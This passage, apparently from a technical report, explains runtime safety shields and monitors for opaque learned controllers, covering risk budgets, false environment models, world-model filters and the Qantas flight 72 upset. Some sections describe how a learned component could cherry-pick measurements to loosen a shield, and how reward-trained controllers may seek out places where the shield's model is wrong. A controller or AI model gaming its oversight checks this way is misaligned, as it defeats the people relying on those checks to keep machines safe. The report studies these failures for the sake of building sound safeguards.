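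Hamlen also showed, in a dissertation, that rewriting can enforce strictly more rules than all the other known approaches combined. This is little direct help for a network with 7 billion parameters, because nobody knows which parameters to change. But the repair in the example changes only what the program receives, and a filter between the sensors and the controller could do that without any access to the network. If the cleaning robot's controller never receives data that depend on whether the family is at home, its timetable can't reveal whether they are. The hard part is building the filter, because a camera picture can show that someone is at home in many ways, including a pair of shoes by the door.

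### Why relative risk gives no overall limit

A limit on the probability of harm is also a rule about sets of runs. In any single run the robot either collides or doesn't, so "a collision has probability at most 0.2" is neither true nor false of that run.

Designers want such limits because a shield that tolerates no risk can block most of a controller's choices. Heck and colleagues tested an agent crossing a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. The agent's training had rewarded only success at the task, and a zero-risk shield allowed 2% of its choices.

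Jansen and other researchers proposed comparing each command with the safest one available. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes this rule and extends it. For every command, the shield computes the lowest probability of a violation that can still be achieved afterwards. It blocks the command if this probability is too high relative to that of the safest command. In the extended version, the shield does the calculation while the robot is on its way to its next decision, for instance while it drives down a corridor, which avoids computing a huge table in advance.

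An example from Heck and colleagues, retold here with a delivery robot, shows why the rule doesn't limit the overall risk. The robot must drive through three passages. The last always carries a 10% chance of a collision. In each of the first two, the robot can drive slowly without risk or fast with a 10% chance of a collision. The limit for the whole trip is 20%, and the shield allows any command that at most doubles the lowest achievable risk.

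At the first passage, the lowest achievable risk is 10%. Driving fast raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, which is less than double, so the shield allows it. The same figures apply at the second passage, so the shield allows driving fast there too. A robot that drives fast through both collides with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

A stricter factor doesn't solve the problem. If the shield allows only one and a half times the lowest risk, the robot must drive slowly through both passages, even though the limit would allow it to drive fast through one. The rule compares the same numbers at both passages because it leaves out the risk already taken, so it permits fast driving in both or in neither.

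The rule has another weakness when some command carries no risk. The lowest risk is then zero, and twice zero is zero, so the shield blocks every command that carries any risk. This happened in all of Heck and colleagues' tests. They also tried a version that allows a fixed amount of extra risk instead of a multiple of the lowest risk, but it often behaved either like the zero-risk shield or like no shield at all. In a power management task, it allowed every choice of an agent that reached a forbidden state with probability 0.479, even when the limit was 0.01.

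### Two rooms and a limit of one half

Keeping a record of the risk already taken is enough for the three passages, but not in general. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can keep every controller within a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 without interfering with some controllers that already respect the limit.

The proof needs only a very small model. A robot enters the left room or the right room with equal probability. In each room, one command is harmless and the other certainly causes a collision. The probability of a collision must be at most 0.5.

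| Command in the left room | Command in the right room | Probability of a collision | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| harmful | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| harmless | harmful | 0.5 | yes |
| harmful | harmful | 1 | no |

If the robot is in the left room and the controller proposes the harmful command, the shield can block it or let it through.

If the shield blocks it, the shield also blocks a controller that is harmful only in the left room. That controller respects the limit, so the shield interferes unnecessarily.

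If the shield lets the command through, it must block the harmful command in the right room, because otherwise a controller that is harmful in both rooms would certainly collide. But then the shield also blocks a controller that is harmful only in the right room, even though that controller stays within the limit too.

More memory or computing power wouldn't solve this problem. The theorem already allows the shield to record everything that has happened, including the probabilities the controller assigned to each command, but the shield still can't observe what the controller would have chosen in the room the robot didn't enter.

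Other limits lead to the same conflict. For a limit of 0.1, one can add a first step that causes a collision with probability 0.05, leads to the two rooms with probability 0.1, and otherwise ends the trip safely. The total probability of a collision is 0.05 + 0.1 × *q*, where *q* is the probability of a collision once the robot has reached the two rooms. The controller meets the limit exactly when *q* is at most 0.5, as before. With a limit of zero the conflict disappears, because any chance of a collision in either room exceeds the limit, so the shield blocks both harmful commands.

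### Shields that choose in advance

Heck and colleagues then considered shields that give up part of one requirement. Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the controller makes the safest choices wherever the shield isn't observing it. It adds up the extra risk along the path taken, weighting each risky choice by the probability of reaching it. When the total would exceed the budget, which is the limit minus the lowest achievable risk, the shield restricts the controller to the safest commands.

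In the three passages, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Driving fast through the first passage uses 0.09 of it. Doing so again would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield makes the robot slow down, and the total risk stays at 19%. In the two rooms, the harmful command uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in whichever room the robot enters, which is exactly the budget, so the shield allows it in both.

The optimistic shield never blocks a controller that respects the limit, but it may protect very little. In the grid with the pit, an agent that chose at random fell in with probability 0.733. An optimistic shield with a limit of 0.05 reduced this only to 0.731, because there are many ways to fall in and each one alone uses only a small part of the limit.

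The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the controller makes the most dangerous choices everywhere else. It keeps every controller within the limit, but it blocks both harmful commands in the two rooms. In the experiments, it was no more permissive than the zero-risk shield.

Heck and colleagues use the term *saturated* for shields between these extremes that are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further controller. The two rooms have infinitely many such shields. For any number *p* between 0 and 1, a saturated shield can let the controller choose the harmful command with probability up to *p* in the left room and up to 1 − *p* in the right. Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one for every model.

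However, they can approach one step by step. The construction starts with the zero-risk shield and a log of the controller's past choices. It permits each logged choice in turn, unless the new permissions together would let some controller exceed the limit. In the two rooms, if the log begins with a harmful choice in the left room, the resulting shield allows that choice there and blocks it in the right room. If the log begins with a harmful choice in the right room, the shield allows it there and blocks it in the left room.

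| Shield for the two rooms | Harmful command on the left | Harmful command on the right | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk | blocked | blocked | 0 |
| Pessimistic | blocked | blocked | 0 |
| Optimistic | allowed | allowed | 1 |
| Built from a log that begins on the left | allowed | blocked | 0.5 |

A shield can also start without a log and add permissions between runs. It then blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next run on. Adding permissions during a run would break the guarantee. If the robot entered the left room by chance, the shield could permit the harmful command there, since it had granted no other permission. If the robot entered the right room instead, the shield could permit the command there for the same reason. The harmful command would go through in either room, so the robot would always collide. To prevent this, the shield has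 to fix which room gets the permission before the robot randomly enters one.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on the grid, on drone deliveries and on power management. Some of their results for shields built from logs of a million steps are:

| Task, agent and limit | Risk without a shield | Choices allowed by the zero-risk shield | Risk with the built shield | Choices it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
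| Grid, reward-driven, 0.1 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 0.100 | 20.2% |
| Grid, reward-driven, 0.2 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 0.125 | 96.8% |
| Power management, reward-driven, 0.05 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.050 | 84.8% |
| Drone, reward-driven, 0.2 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Drone, cautious, 0.2 | 0.014 | 55.4% | 0.011 | 85.5% |
| Drone, random, 0.2 | 0.962 | 72.2% | 0.000 | 72.2% |

The built shields kept risk within every limit and often allowed far more than the zero-risk shield. They also interfered with agents that needed no correction. The cautious drone agent had a risk of 1.4% under a limit of 20%, but the shield still blocked about one in seven of its choices. For the random drone agent, the log brought no improvement, probably because random behaviour produces so many different histories that few recur.

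Shields that started without a log were usually only slightly less permissive than those that started with one. They answered at least 700 queries a second on a single processor core, which is fast enough for many robots. However, their permissions apply to particular histories, and the largest model tested had about 87,000 states.

### Dividing a risk budget

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) proved that their shield is safe and lets through every controller that respects the limit, provided that the program computes the lowest achievable risks exactly. With approximate values, the shield is still safe, and the loss of reward has a known bound. These results seem at first to contradict the impossibility theorem.

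The difference is that their shield requires more from the controller. It keeps a budget *y*, the probability of a violation that it can still permit. With every command *a*, the controller must also output a budget *v*(*s*′) for each possible next state *s*′. The shield accepts this division if the expected next budget is no higher than the current one:

Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *v*(*s*′) ≤ *y*

Each state's risk budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. A state in which a violation has occurred must therefore have a budget of 1.

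This condition is enough to prove safety. The budget starts at or below the limit, and its expected value never rises. The budget is 1 in every run that has ended in a violation and at least zero in every other run, so its expected value is at least the probability of a violation. That probability therefore can't exceed the limit.

In the two-room example, the controller starts with a budget of 0.5 and must divide it between the rooms before entering one. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The shield then allows the harmful command on the left and blocks it on the right. The controller can also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each room, which lets it choose the harmful command with probability 0.5 in either. It can't assign 1 to both, because the expected budget would be 1. Each way of using up the budget corresponds to one of the saturated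 shields, so the controller in effect chooses the one that suits it.

Heck and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because it relies on two controllers being indistinguishable until the robot is in a room. A controller that is harmful only in the left room and one that is harmful only in the right room now divide the budget differently before the room is randomly chosen. The shield can therefore let both run uncorrected. No division of the budget is acceptable for a controller that is harmful in both rooms, so the shield has to correct it somewhere.

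### What opacity costs

If a rule tolerates no risk, a shield works just as well without seeing inside the controller. If the rule allows risk up to a limit between 0 and 1, the shield can still keep every controller safe. However, without information about what the controller would do in other situations, it must sometimes block a controller that already stays within the limit.

The risk budget provides some of this information. If the controller assigns the whole budget to the left room and then proposes the harmful command in the right one, the shield blocks the command. A misleading division can't push the risk above the limit, but it leads to interventions that an accurate one would have avoided.

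A program could also run a copy of the controller. Before allowing the harmful command on the left, it could give the copy the input the controller would have received on the right and check which command the copy proposes. This requires no understanding of the network's parameters. With a camera-driven robot, however, someone would have to generate realistic pictures for every branch that chance might have taken, and the check would be worthless if the controller reacted differently to generated pictures than to real ones.

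A vision-language-action model outputs only movements, so using it with this kind of shield would require further training or another component to divide the budget. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divided the budget with a simple rule instead of training the controller to do it. The rule starts from the lowest achievable risk in every next state and adds the same amount to each, as much as the budget allows.

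This rule always assigns 0.5 to each room in the two-room example. A controller that chooses the harmful command only in the left room respects the limit, but the shield would let it choose that command only half the time. The rule is safe, and the controller does not have to plan its risks, but the shield is no longer as permissive as the theorem guarantees.

### Learning the probabilities from samples

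The budget calculation requires the transition probabilities, which designers seldom know. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate them by trying every command in every state of a simulator many times. For each possible next state, they compute an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield then uses the most dangerous probabilities that fit the intervals.

Suppose a command never leads to a collision in 100 trials. Under the formula used, the 95% interval for the probability of a collision runs from 0 to about 3.6%. But the guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once, so the permitted 5% chance of error has to be divided among them, which makes each interval wider. With 1,000 probabilities to estimate, the interval from the same 100 trials reaches about 10%. If the command instead had no collisions in 10,000 trials, the interval would reach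 only about 0.1%.

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and command. The intervals contain the true probabilities with an overall confidence of at least 95%. If they do, the probability of a violation is within the limit; otherwise, it may exceed the limit.

One of the tasks was a version of Pacman in which the agent had to collect coins while keeping the probability of meeting the ghost to at most 5%. The 28 free cells allow up to 2^28 arrangements of coins, about 268 million, for every position of Pacman and the ghost. The coins don't affect the risk of meeting the ghost, so the shield ignored them and needed only 4,624 states.

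In the experiments, the shields based on intervals stayed within the limits, while shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often exceeded them when samples were few. But each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, too few to tell a 5% risk from a 10% risk, so the proof is better evidence of safety than these measurements. The intervals also made the shields more cautious. In a version of Pacman where the agent sometimes slipped, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the agents earned almost as much reward as they did when the shield had the true probabilities.

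No number of samples can prove that an outcome is impossible, since it may just be very rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer supplies a list of the transitions that can occur, or that every transition that can occur has at least a known minimum probability, which the samples cannot confirm. If that minimum is 5% and the outcomes observed so far account for at least 96% of the probability, at most 4% remains, which is too little for another outcome.

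## When the environment does what the shield's model excludes

A model built from samples can miss a rare outcome, and one written by hand can contain a wrong number. In the braking example, a shield that needs 0.1 seconds to act and assumes braking at 5 m/s² lets the car travel at 10 m/s until an obstacle is 11 metres away. Suppose the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The car covers 1 metre before they take hold, which leaves 10 metres, but it needs 100/8 = 12.5 metres to stop. The square of the impact speed is 100 − 2 × 4 × 10 = 20, so the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h. The wrong braking figure alone causes the crash, since the shield had full control of the brakes, exact measurements, the right rule and correct arithmetic.

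### Broad models and narrow ones

The engineer could have prevented the collision by assuming weaker brakes. At 10 m/s, with the same delay, the last distance at which the shield can order full braking depends on the weakest braking that the model allows:

| Weakest braking in the model | Last safe distance |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 11 m |
| 4 m/s² | 13.5 m |
| 2 m/s² | 26 m |
| 1 m/s² | 51 m |

A model that allows for braking as weak as 1 m/s² may hold even on ice, but it makes the car brake 40 metres too early on a dry road, and the car would hardly move in city traffic. A model that assumes stronger braking lets the car drive normally but is wrong when the road is icy.

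A false model can also make a shield too strict. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield whose assumptions fail may block useful behaviour or prevent the machine from ever finishing its task. Its method detects the failed assumption while the machine runs and rewrites it using inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from examples. The repaired shield is only as reliable as the inferred rule, and a later event may contradict that rule.

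### Detecting a false model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives run-time checks from the safety proof. In its example, a controller sets the net flow *f* into a water tank, between −1 and 1 litre a second, and decides again after at most ε seconds. If the tank holds *x* litres and its maximum is *m*, the proof allows any flow up to (*m* − *x*)/ε. With 99.5 litres in a 100-litre tank and one second between decisions, the limit is 0.5 litres a second.

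Checking the safety rule directly would be useless, because the alarm would go off only once the tank had overflowed. ModelPlex produces three other checks:

- The *controller monitor* tests each command before it goes out and replaces any that the verified controller could not have chosen. This is an ordinary shield.
- The *model monitor* tests whether the last change fits the model. The new level must equal the old level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time, with some slack for effects that the model neglects.
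- The *prediction monitor* tests whether a command would still be safe if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

A theorem prover builds these checks and proves them correct. If a run passes the model monitor, the original safety proof applies to the run up to that point.

The model monitor isn't enough in the car example because its alarm comes too late. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the car's speed is 9.6 m/s instead of the predicted 9.5, so the monitor correctly raises an alarm. By then the obstacle is about 9 metres away and the car needs 11.5 metres to stop. A prediction monitor that allowed for braking 1 m/s² weaker than the model predicts would have prevented the collision by triggering full braking at 13.5 metres. A broader model would have required braking at the same distance, so the prediction monitor has the same trade-off.

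Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety after a deviation only if the deviation stays within the stated bound. They add that no guarantee is possible for a system that may be arbitrarily far from its model. Without a bound, the monitors still detect deviations when the sensors take a reading, and the fallback can start early but may fail.

How soon the alarm comes also depends on how the controller drives. If worn brakes always deliver four fifths of the commanded braking, the first gentle stop reveals the fault. On a slippery road, gentle braking works as the model predicts, and the error appears only when the car brakes hard. A controller that always brakes gently can therefore pass many checks without producing any evidence about an emergency stop.

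### Acting after the alarm

Once a monitor finds that the model is false, the list of verified commands is no longer justified. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) responds to this with a method called justified speculative control. At each step, a monitor checks whether the last change in the environment fits the model. If it does, the learned controller may choose only verified commands; otherwise, it may choose any command.

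This resembles the "paradise state" of Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, which also allows every action once the environment has done something the model excludes. Fulton and Platzer's restriction, however, applies again as soon as a change fits the model. The proof may still not hold, since the machine may by then be in a state from which no command is safe.

They tested the method in a simulation of a car following another. After training, they ran each controller from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those in which even full braking would have caused a crash. In a second experiment, the simulator shifted the relative position of the cars by two units in 5% of steps, which the model excluded. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

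| Controller and simulator | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, model accurate | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Restricted, model accurate | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Unrestricted, with shifts | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |
| Restricted, with shifts | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |

The count of zero is consistent with the theorem that the car never violates the safety rule as long as every change fits the model. The paper's text also states that the restricted controller fell behind less often, but according to the counts it fell behind more often. The controller lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states, so most of its safety came from keeping far away.

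In one variant, the controller earned a reward for returning to states the model describes. When shifts occurred in half of all steps, this variant crashed from 34 starting states and the original from 41. The paper gives a single count for each, so the difference could be due to chance.

After the environment first changes in a way that contradicts the shield's model, the safety proof no longer guarantees anything. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this point about all the formal methods it reviews, including justified speculative control, and calls for guarantees that don't depend on knowing a single correct model in advance.

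### Shields that measure what they don't know

Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield offers such a guarantee when the designer knows the form of the model but not all of its parameter values. In one example, a train's real acceleration is θ*u* + φ, where *u* is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The shield starts with cautious bounds on both and tightens them as measurements arrive. A theorem prover has already established that the train is safe for any values within the bounds.

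Suppose the sensor that measures the car's braking has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the designer accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the lower bound on braking is too high. A single reading of 4.2 m/s² gives a bound of 4.2 − 4.75 × 0.5, or about 1.82 m/s². If 100 independent readings average 4.2 m/s², their errors largely cancel and the bound rises to about 3.96 m/s². The braking distance the shield must assume at 10 m/s falls from 27 metres to 12.6 metres.

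Every such update uses part of a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the designer tolerates. Once the budget is used up, the bounds no longer change. Feng and colleagues proved that with a budget of ε, a run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any controller if the environment is "compatible", meaning that it has the stated form and its measurement errors follow the stated distribution.

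A learned component can decide which measurements to average and how much of the budget to use on them. This could allow p-hacking, which means selecting data until they support the desired result. For example, the component could measure the brakes ten times and keep only the most favorable reading, and the shield would then let the car get too close to obstacles. Feng and colleagues prevent this with two rules that don't require anyone to inspect the component. It must make these choices without access to the measured values, and no measurement may count in more than one control cycle.

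In the simulations, the shielded controllers never crashed, while the unshielded ones crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training, depending on the task. Adapting also improved performance. A train carrying goods over a hill earned an average reward of 7.0 with the adaptive shield, 5.5 with a permanently cautious one, and 8.3 with no shield, though the unshielded train crashed about 111 times in training. The simulators were compatible by design, so the absence of crashes supports the proof and the code but can't show that real trains and tracks are compatible. If it starts to rain after the measurements, θ may change, and the shield would keep relying on a bound that is no longer true.

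For a quantity that varies from place to place, such as the slope of a railway track, the designer can state the most it can change per metre. The shield then treats a measurement as exact at the point where the train took it and allows for a larger error with each metre travelled since.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead continuously re-estimates the shield's model from data the agent generates. The agent must sometimes take the risk of trying commands that the shield currently blocks, because it would otherwise get no data on whether they are safe.

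### Neural networks as environment models

Nobody has a short list of equations for some tasks, such as tipping a tomato into a bin with a robot arm, so researchers train a *world model*. This is a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how a command will change that state. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes an early shield that used the agent's own world model to predict where each command would lead. The shield was designed to minimise the number of unsafe states visited, which is a weaker goal than never visiting one.

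A world model can be wrong without signaling any uncertainty. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained one on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One existing safety filter treats disagreement among several trained networks as a warning. The networks' outputs still agreed in the slippery zone, and the car collided. Cao and Bansal call this being "confidently wrong". Another filter compared its safety estimates with later estimates from the same world model, which were wrong in the same way, so it didn't adapt either.

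Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show one step later. When the errors grow, it widens the range of possible next states and evaluates the command by the worst of them. It steered the car away from the obstacle in time. On a real robot arm, it also prevented at least twice as many failures as any of the other filters when the camera images arrived late.

Cao and Bansal's theorem is much weaker than these results might suggest. It limits the share of time steps at which the prediction error exceeds the range that the filter considers. With their settings for a simulated arm and a run of 200 steps, the limit is 38.5%, and it holds with a probability of at least 95%. Those steps could be the ones at which the arm is next to the obstacle. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

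Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, put an upper limit on a more useful quantity, the probability that the filter accepts a hazard, meaning a command after which the backup controller can no longer keep the robot safe. The filter scores every command, and its designers set the threshold for acceptance by testing it on recorded hazards kept out of training. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 such hazards. The limit holds on average over possible sets of recordings and new hazards, and only if the new hazard is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, as if all were drawn from the same pool.

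This safety also reduces freedom of movement. Mootz and colleagues group similar situations and commands, and consider filters that make one decision per group. If 30 of 100 safe commands share a group with a recorded hazard, a filter that rejects every recorded hazard must also reject at least those 30.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, let the user state the constraint in ordinary language, for example by naming an object the robot must not disturb. A learned network estimates whether a command would violate it, and a safety margin allows for errors in the estimate. They found fewer violations in their experiments, but there is no proof that the margin is large enough.

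### True in every state or true on average

Guarantees about learned models can rest on different assumptions about the model's error. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that a barrier function computed on latent states keeps the real system safe if the world model's error is small enough. According to Mootz and colleagues, this error is the largest anywhere in a region of states. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes only that the error is small "along the trajectories considered", so it may be large elsewhere.

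If the shield's model is right in every state the machine can reach, the guarantee covers any controller, however opaque, because it doesn't matter which of those states the controller visits. If the model is right only on average, that average depends on how often the machine is in each state, which the controller influences.

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 20 left-or-right decisions on every trip, and exactly one sequence of turns leads through a narrow gap. The shield's model is correct everywhere except at the gap, which it treats as safe even though the robot hits a shelf on one in ten trips through it.

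| | Random turns | Controller rewarded for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trips through the gap | 1 in 1,048,576 | every trip, if the gap is the fastest route |
| Trips with a collision | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 |

An engineer who tested the model on 100,000 random trips would have a 91% chance of never encountering the gap. The model is wrong on fewer than one in a million such trips, but that rate no longer holds once the controller is trained for speed, even though the warehouse, the model and the shield are unchanged. If the reward also penalises collisions, the controller may learn to avoid the gap, but only after hitting the shelf.

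The limit on accepted hazards has the same weakness. A filter may miss only 1% of hazards drawn from the same pool as the recordings, but if a controller keeps proposing one of those missed hazards, the filter misses it every time. A high reward for the command is enough to cause this. The filter's interventions can also undermine the premise behind the limit. Cao and Bansal point out that they produce recovery movements that may be missing from the calibration runs.

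| Method | Premise about the environment | Can the controller's choice of states make it false? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete shield | The model includes every possible outcome | No |
| ModelPlex after a deviation | The deviation never exceeds the stated bound | No |
| Feng and colleagues | The model's form and the distribution of measurement errors are correct | No |
| *Latent Representations for Control Design* | The error is small throughout a region | No |
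| *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding* | The error is small on the trajectories considered | Yes |
| Mootz and colleagues | New hazards resemble the recorded ones | Yes |
| Cao and Bansal | New runs resemble the calibration runs | Yes |

The "No" entries depend on including every state the controller can bring about, such as the worn valve in the water tank example. The premises behind these entries are also hard to establish for a neural world model, because sampling shows its typical error, not its largest one. Average-case premises are easier to test, but the test has to use the controller that will run the machine, and retraining that controller can invalidate the result.

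A shield can also keep the machine out of states where nobody has checked the model, as Corsi and colleagues' shield does with areas beyond the sensors' range. For a learned model, this requires a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar states. The filter based on disagreement among networks is meant to recognise them, but it missed the slippery zone, and in a simulated arm task it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the robot frequently stalled.

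### Evidence that controllers exploit model errors

A shield lets a dangerous command through only when its model wrongly permits it. If such a command earns a high reward, reinforcement learning should make the controller issue it more often. The effect should be weaker in imitation learning, which doesn't optimise for reward.

There is little direct experimental evidence for this. *RECREG* (2026), which trains a controller together with a learned backup, comes closest. It warns that if the shield wrongly lets unsafe commands through early in training, the controller may get stuck proposing commands that are unsafe but highly rewarded. The method therefore changes how the controller learns from reward so that safety counts too. The paper presents this risk as a reason for the design and doesn't measure how often it occurs.

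The other experiments weren't built to detect exploitation. Fulton and Platzer's simulator shifted the cars at random, so their controller couldn't seek out a place where the model was wrong. Cao and Bansal's slippery zone was such a place, but they tested how filters respond to it, not whether training draws a controller there. A direct test would make a shield's model wrong in a known place, put a reward just beyond that place, and count how often the controller enters it before and after training.

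## When the shield misreads the state of the world

A shield with a correct model can still send a harmful command if it uses the wrong state. The automatic flight protection on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, did this on 7 October 2008. The protection lowers the nose when the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings, is so large that the wings may lose lift. It can override the pilots, as a shield can override a learned controller.

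Three separate units supplied the flight computers with this angle. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the computers normally averaged the readings of units 1 and 2. If either reading differed sharply from those of the other two units, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead. On flight 72, unit 1 sent brief false readings of 50.6 degrees while the true angle was about 2.3 degrees. The computers ignored the first, but another was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. They averaged it with unit 2's correct reading and got about 26 degrees. They then moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees to push the nose down. Airbus simulated the event and told the ATSB that the pilots' sidesticks would not have affected the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

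The manoeuvre threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members, 12 people seriously. Lowering the nose would have been the right response if the aircraft had really been flying at 26 degrees. The computers followed their design, but the design had a flaw that no review, test or simulation during development had revealed. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours, and the certification rules allowed an event this severe at that rate. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

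The designers had limited the protection near the ground, where a false alarm would be most dangerous. Below 500 feet, it acted only after a high reading had lasted two seconds. The computers rejected any unit whose readings stayed wrong for more than one second, so a false spike could not trigger the protection. Waiting for confirmation also delays the response to real danger, as when Uber's software held back emergency braking for a second.

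### Networks that tell the shield where it is

The tank's shield gets the water level from a gauge, and a robot arm can measure the angles of its own joints. No comparable instrument detects a child standing in front of the robot. Instead, a neural network usually turns a camera image into one of the states in the shield's table, because nobody knows how to write the rule by hand. The shield's proof covers the table but not the network that chooses the state.

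The learned controller often contains such a network already, and using it for the shield as well saves computing time, but one mistake can then affect both. Suppose the shared network misses a person in one picture out of 1,000. The controller and the shield both miss the person in that picture, and the shield approves the command to drive on because its table lists the path as clear. If they had separate networks with that error rate and independent errors, both would miss the person in only one picture out of a million.

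A shield that shares the controller's perception is still useful in the other 999 pictures, where the network detects the person but the controller may drive on anyway. It doesn't protect against bad decisions caused by misperception.

Sharing perception also weakens the claim that the shield works whatever happens inside the controller, because part of the controller now determines which state the shield looks up. If engineers retrain the whole controller, including its image processing, they also change the shield's perception, even if they leave the shield's table unchanged.

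Two separate networks are better, but their errors may not be independent. If both were trained on pictures with few people in dark clothes at night, both may miss such a person. Similarly, in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, several networks' predictions agreed but were all wrong. A different kind of sensor, such as a pressure mat on the floor, is less likely to fail for the same reason as a camera.

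### Sets of possible states

A shield can also use the shared network's output more cautiously than the controller does. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the network output a set of possible states instead of a single best guess. They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot standing in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The robot had 15 possible states, combining five positions with three headings, and could go straight, turn left or turn right.

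The method, conformal prediction, needs labelled pictures that the network has not trained on. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each picture, the network gives every state a score.
2. Engineers look up the score of the true state in each labelled picture and choose a threshold that, say, 95% of these scores reach.
3. While the robot is running, every state whose score reaches the threshold goes into the set.
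4. The shield looks up each state in the set and allows only the commands that are permitted in all of them.

A clear picture usually produces a set with one state, and an ambiguous picture produces a larger set. If new pictures come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the true state with at least 95% probability. This holds even if the network is poor, because a poor network produces larger sets.

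When the set of possible states is large, the shield may have no command to allow. At the left edge of the taxiway with the nose pointing left, only a right turn keeps the aircraft on the taxiway, and at the right edge with the nose pointing right, only a left turn does. If a blurred picture puts both states into the set, the shield can't allow any command, because none is safe in both. Scarbro and colleagues call this situation "stuck".

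They collected 5,500 pictures, used 15% of them for calibration, and tried target probabilities of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. With higher targets, the robot left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. At 95% it seldom got stuck, and it completed its run more often than with a simpler shield that relied on the network's best guess. At 99% and 99.5% it completed its run less often than with the simpler shield.

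The table also grows quickly, because 15 states can form 32,767 non-empty sets. Scarbro and colleagues suggest computing entries only for the sets that come up.

### How small risks add up

Scarbro and colleagues' shield tolerates risk up to a limit λ, which is the same in every state. Like the shield in the delivery robot example, it calculates the lowest risk still achievable after each command, here within a fixed number of steps. It blocks the command if this risk exceeds λ, whereas the delivery robot's shield compares the risk with that of the safest command.

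With a fixed limit there is an overall bound. Scarbro and colleagues proved that the probability of a violation within *n* steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^*n*

The proof assumes that the shield always knows the true state, that the machine starts in a state with a permitted command, and that it never reaches a safe state without one. Each permitted command then avoids a violation with probability at least 1 − λ, and if it does, the next state also has a permitted command. The probability of remaining safe for *n* steps is therefore at least (1 − λ)^*n*.

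| Risk limit per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 1% | 9.5% |

A limit of one in a hundred per step is weak for a robot that receives 20 commands a second, because the robot completes 100 steps in five seconds. To keep the bound at 1% for an hour, the limit per step would have to be about one in seven million.

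These figures are upper limits, and most controllers would stay well below them, but the formula can't be improved without further information. Suppose a machine always has two commands, one harmless and one that causes a crash with probability λ. The shield allows the risky command at every step, because the harmless one will still be available afterwards. A controller that always chooses the risky command reaches the bound exactly, and the guarantee has to cover this case because an opaque controller might behave that way. Making the shield look further ahead doesn't help, because its calculation assumes that the machine will choose safely after the current command.

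The assumption that the shield always permits at least one command can also fail. Scarbro and colleagues built a model in which a command the shield allows almost certainly leads to a state where the shield allows none. They recommend handing control to a person or ending the run in such cases. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop, but in the air it would need another fallback.

Errors in perception accumulate in the same way. If a set misses the true state in one picture out of 20, and the misses are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one miss in 20 steps. A miss doesn't always cause a crash, because the permitted command may also be safe in the true state. Scarbro and colleagues have no overall bound for this case. The formula above requires perfect perception, so it doesn't apply to their experiments.

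### When the controller leaves the calibration data behind

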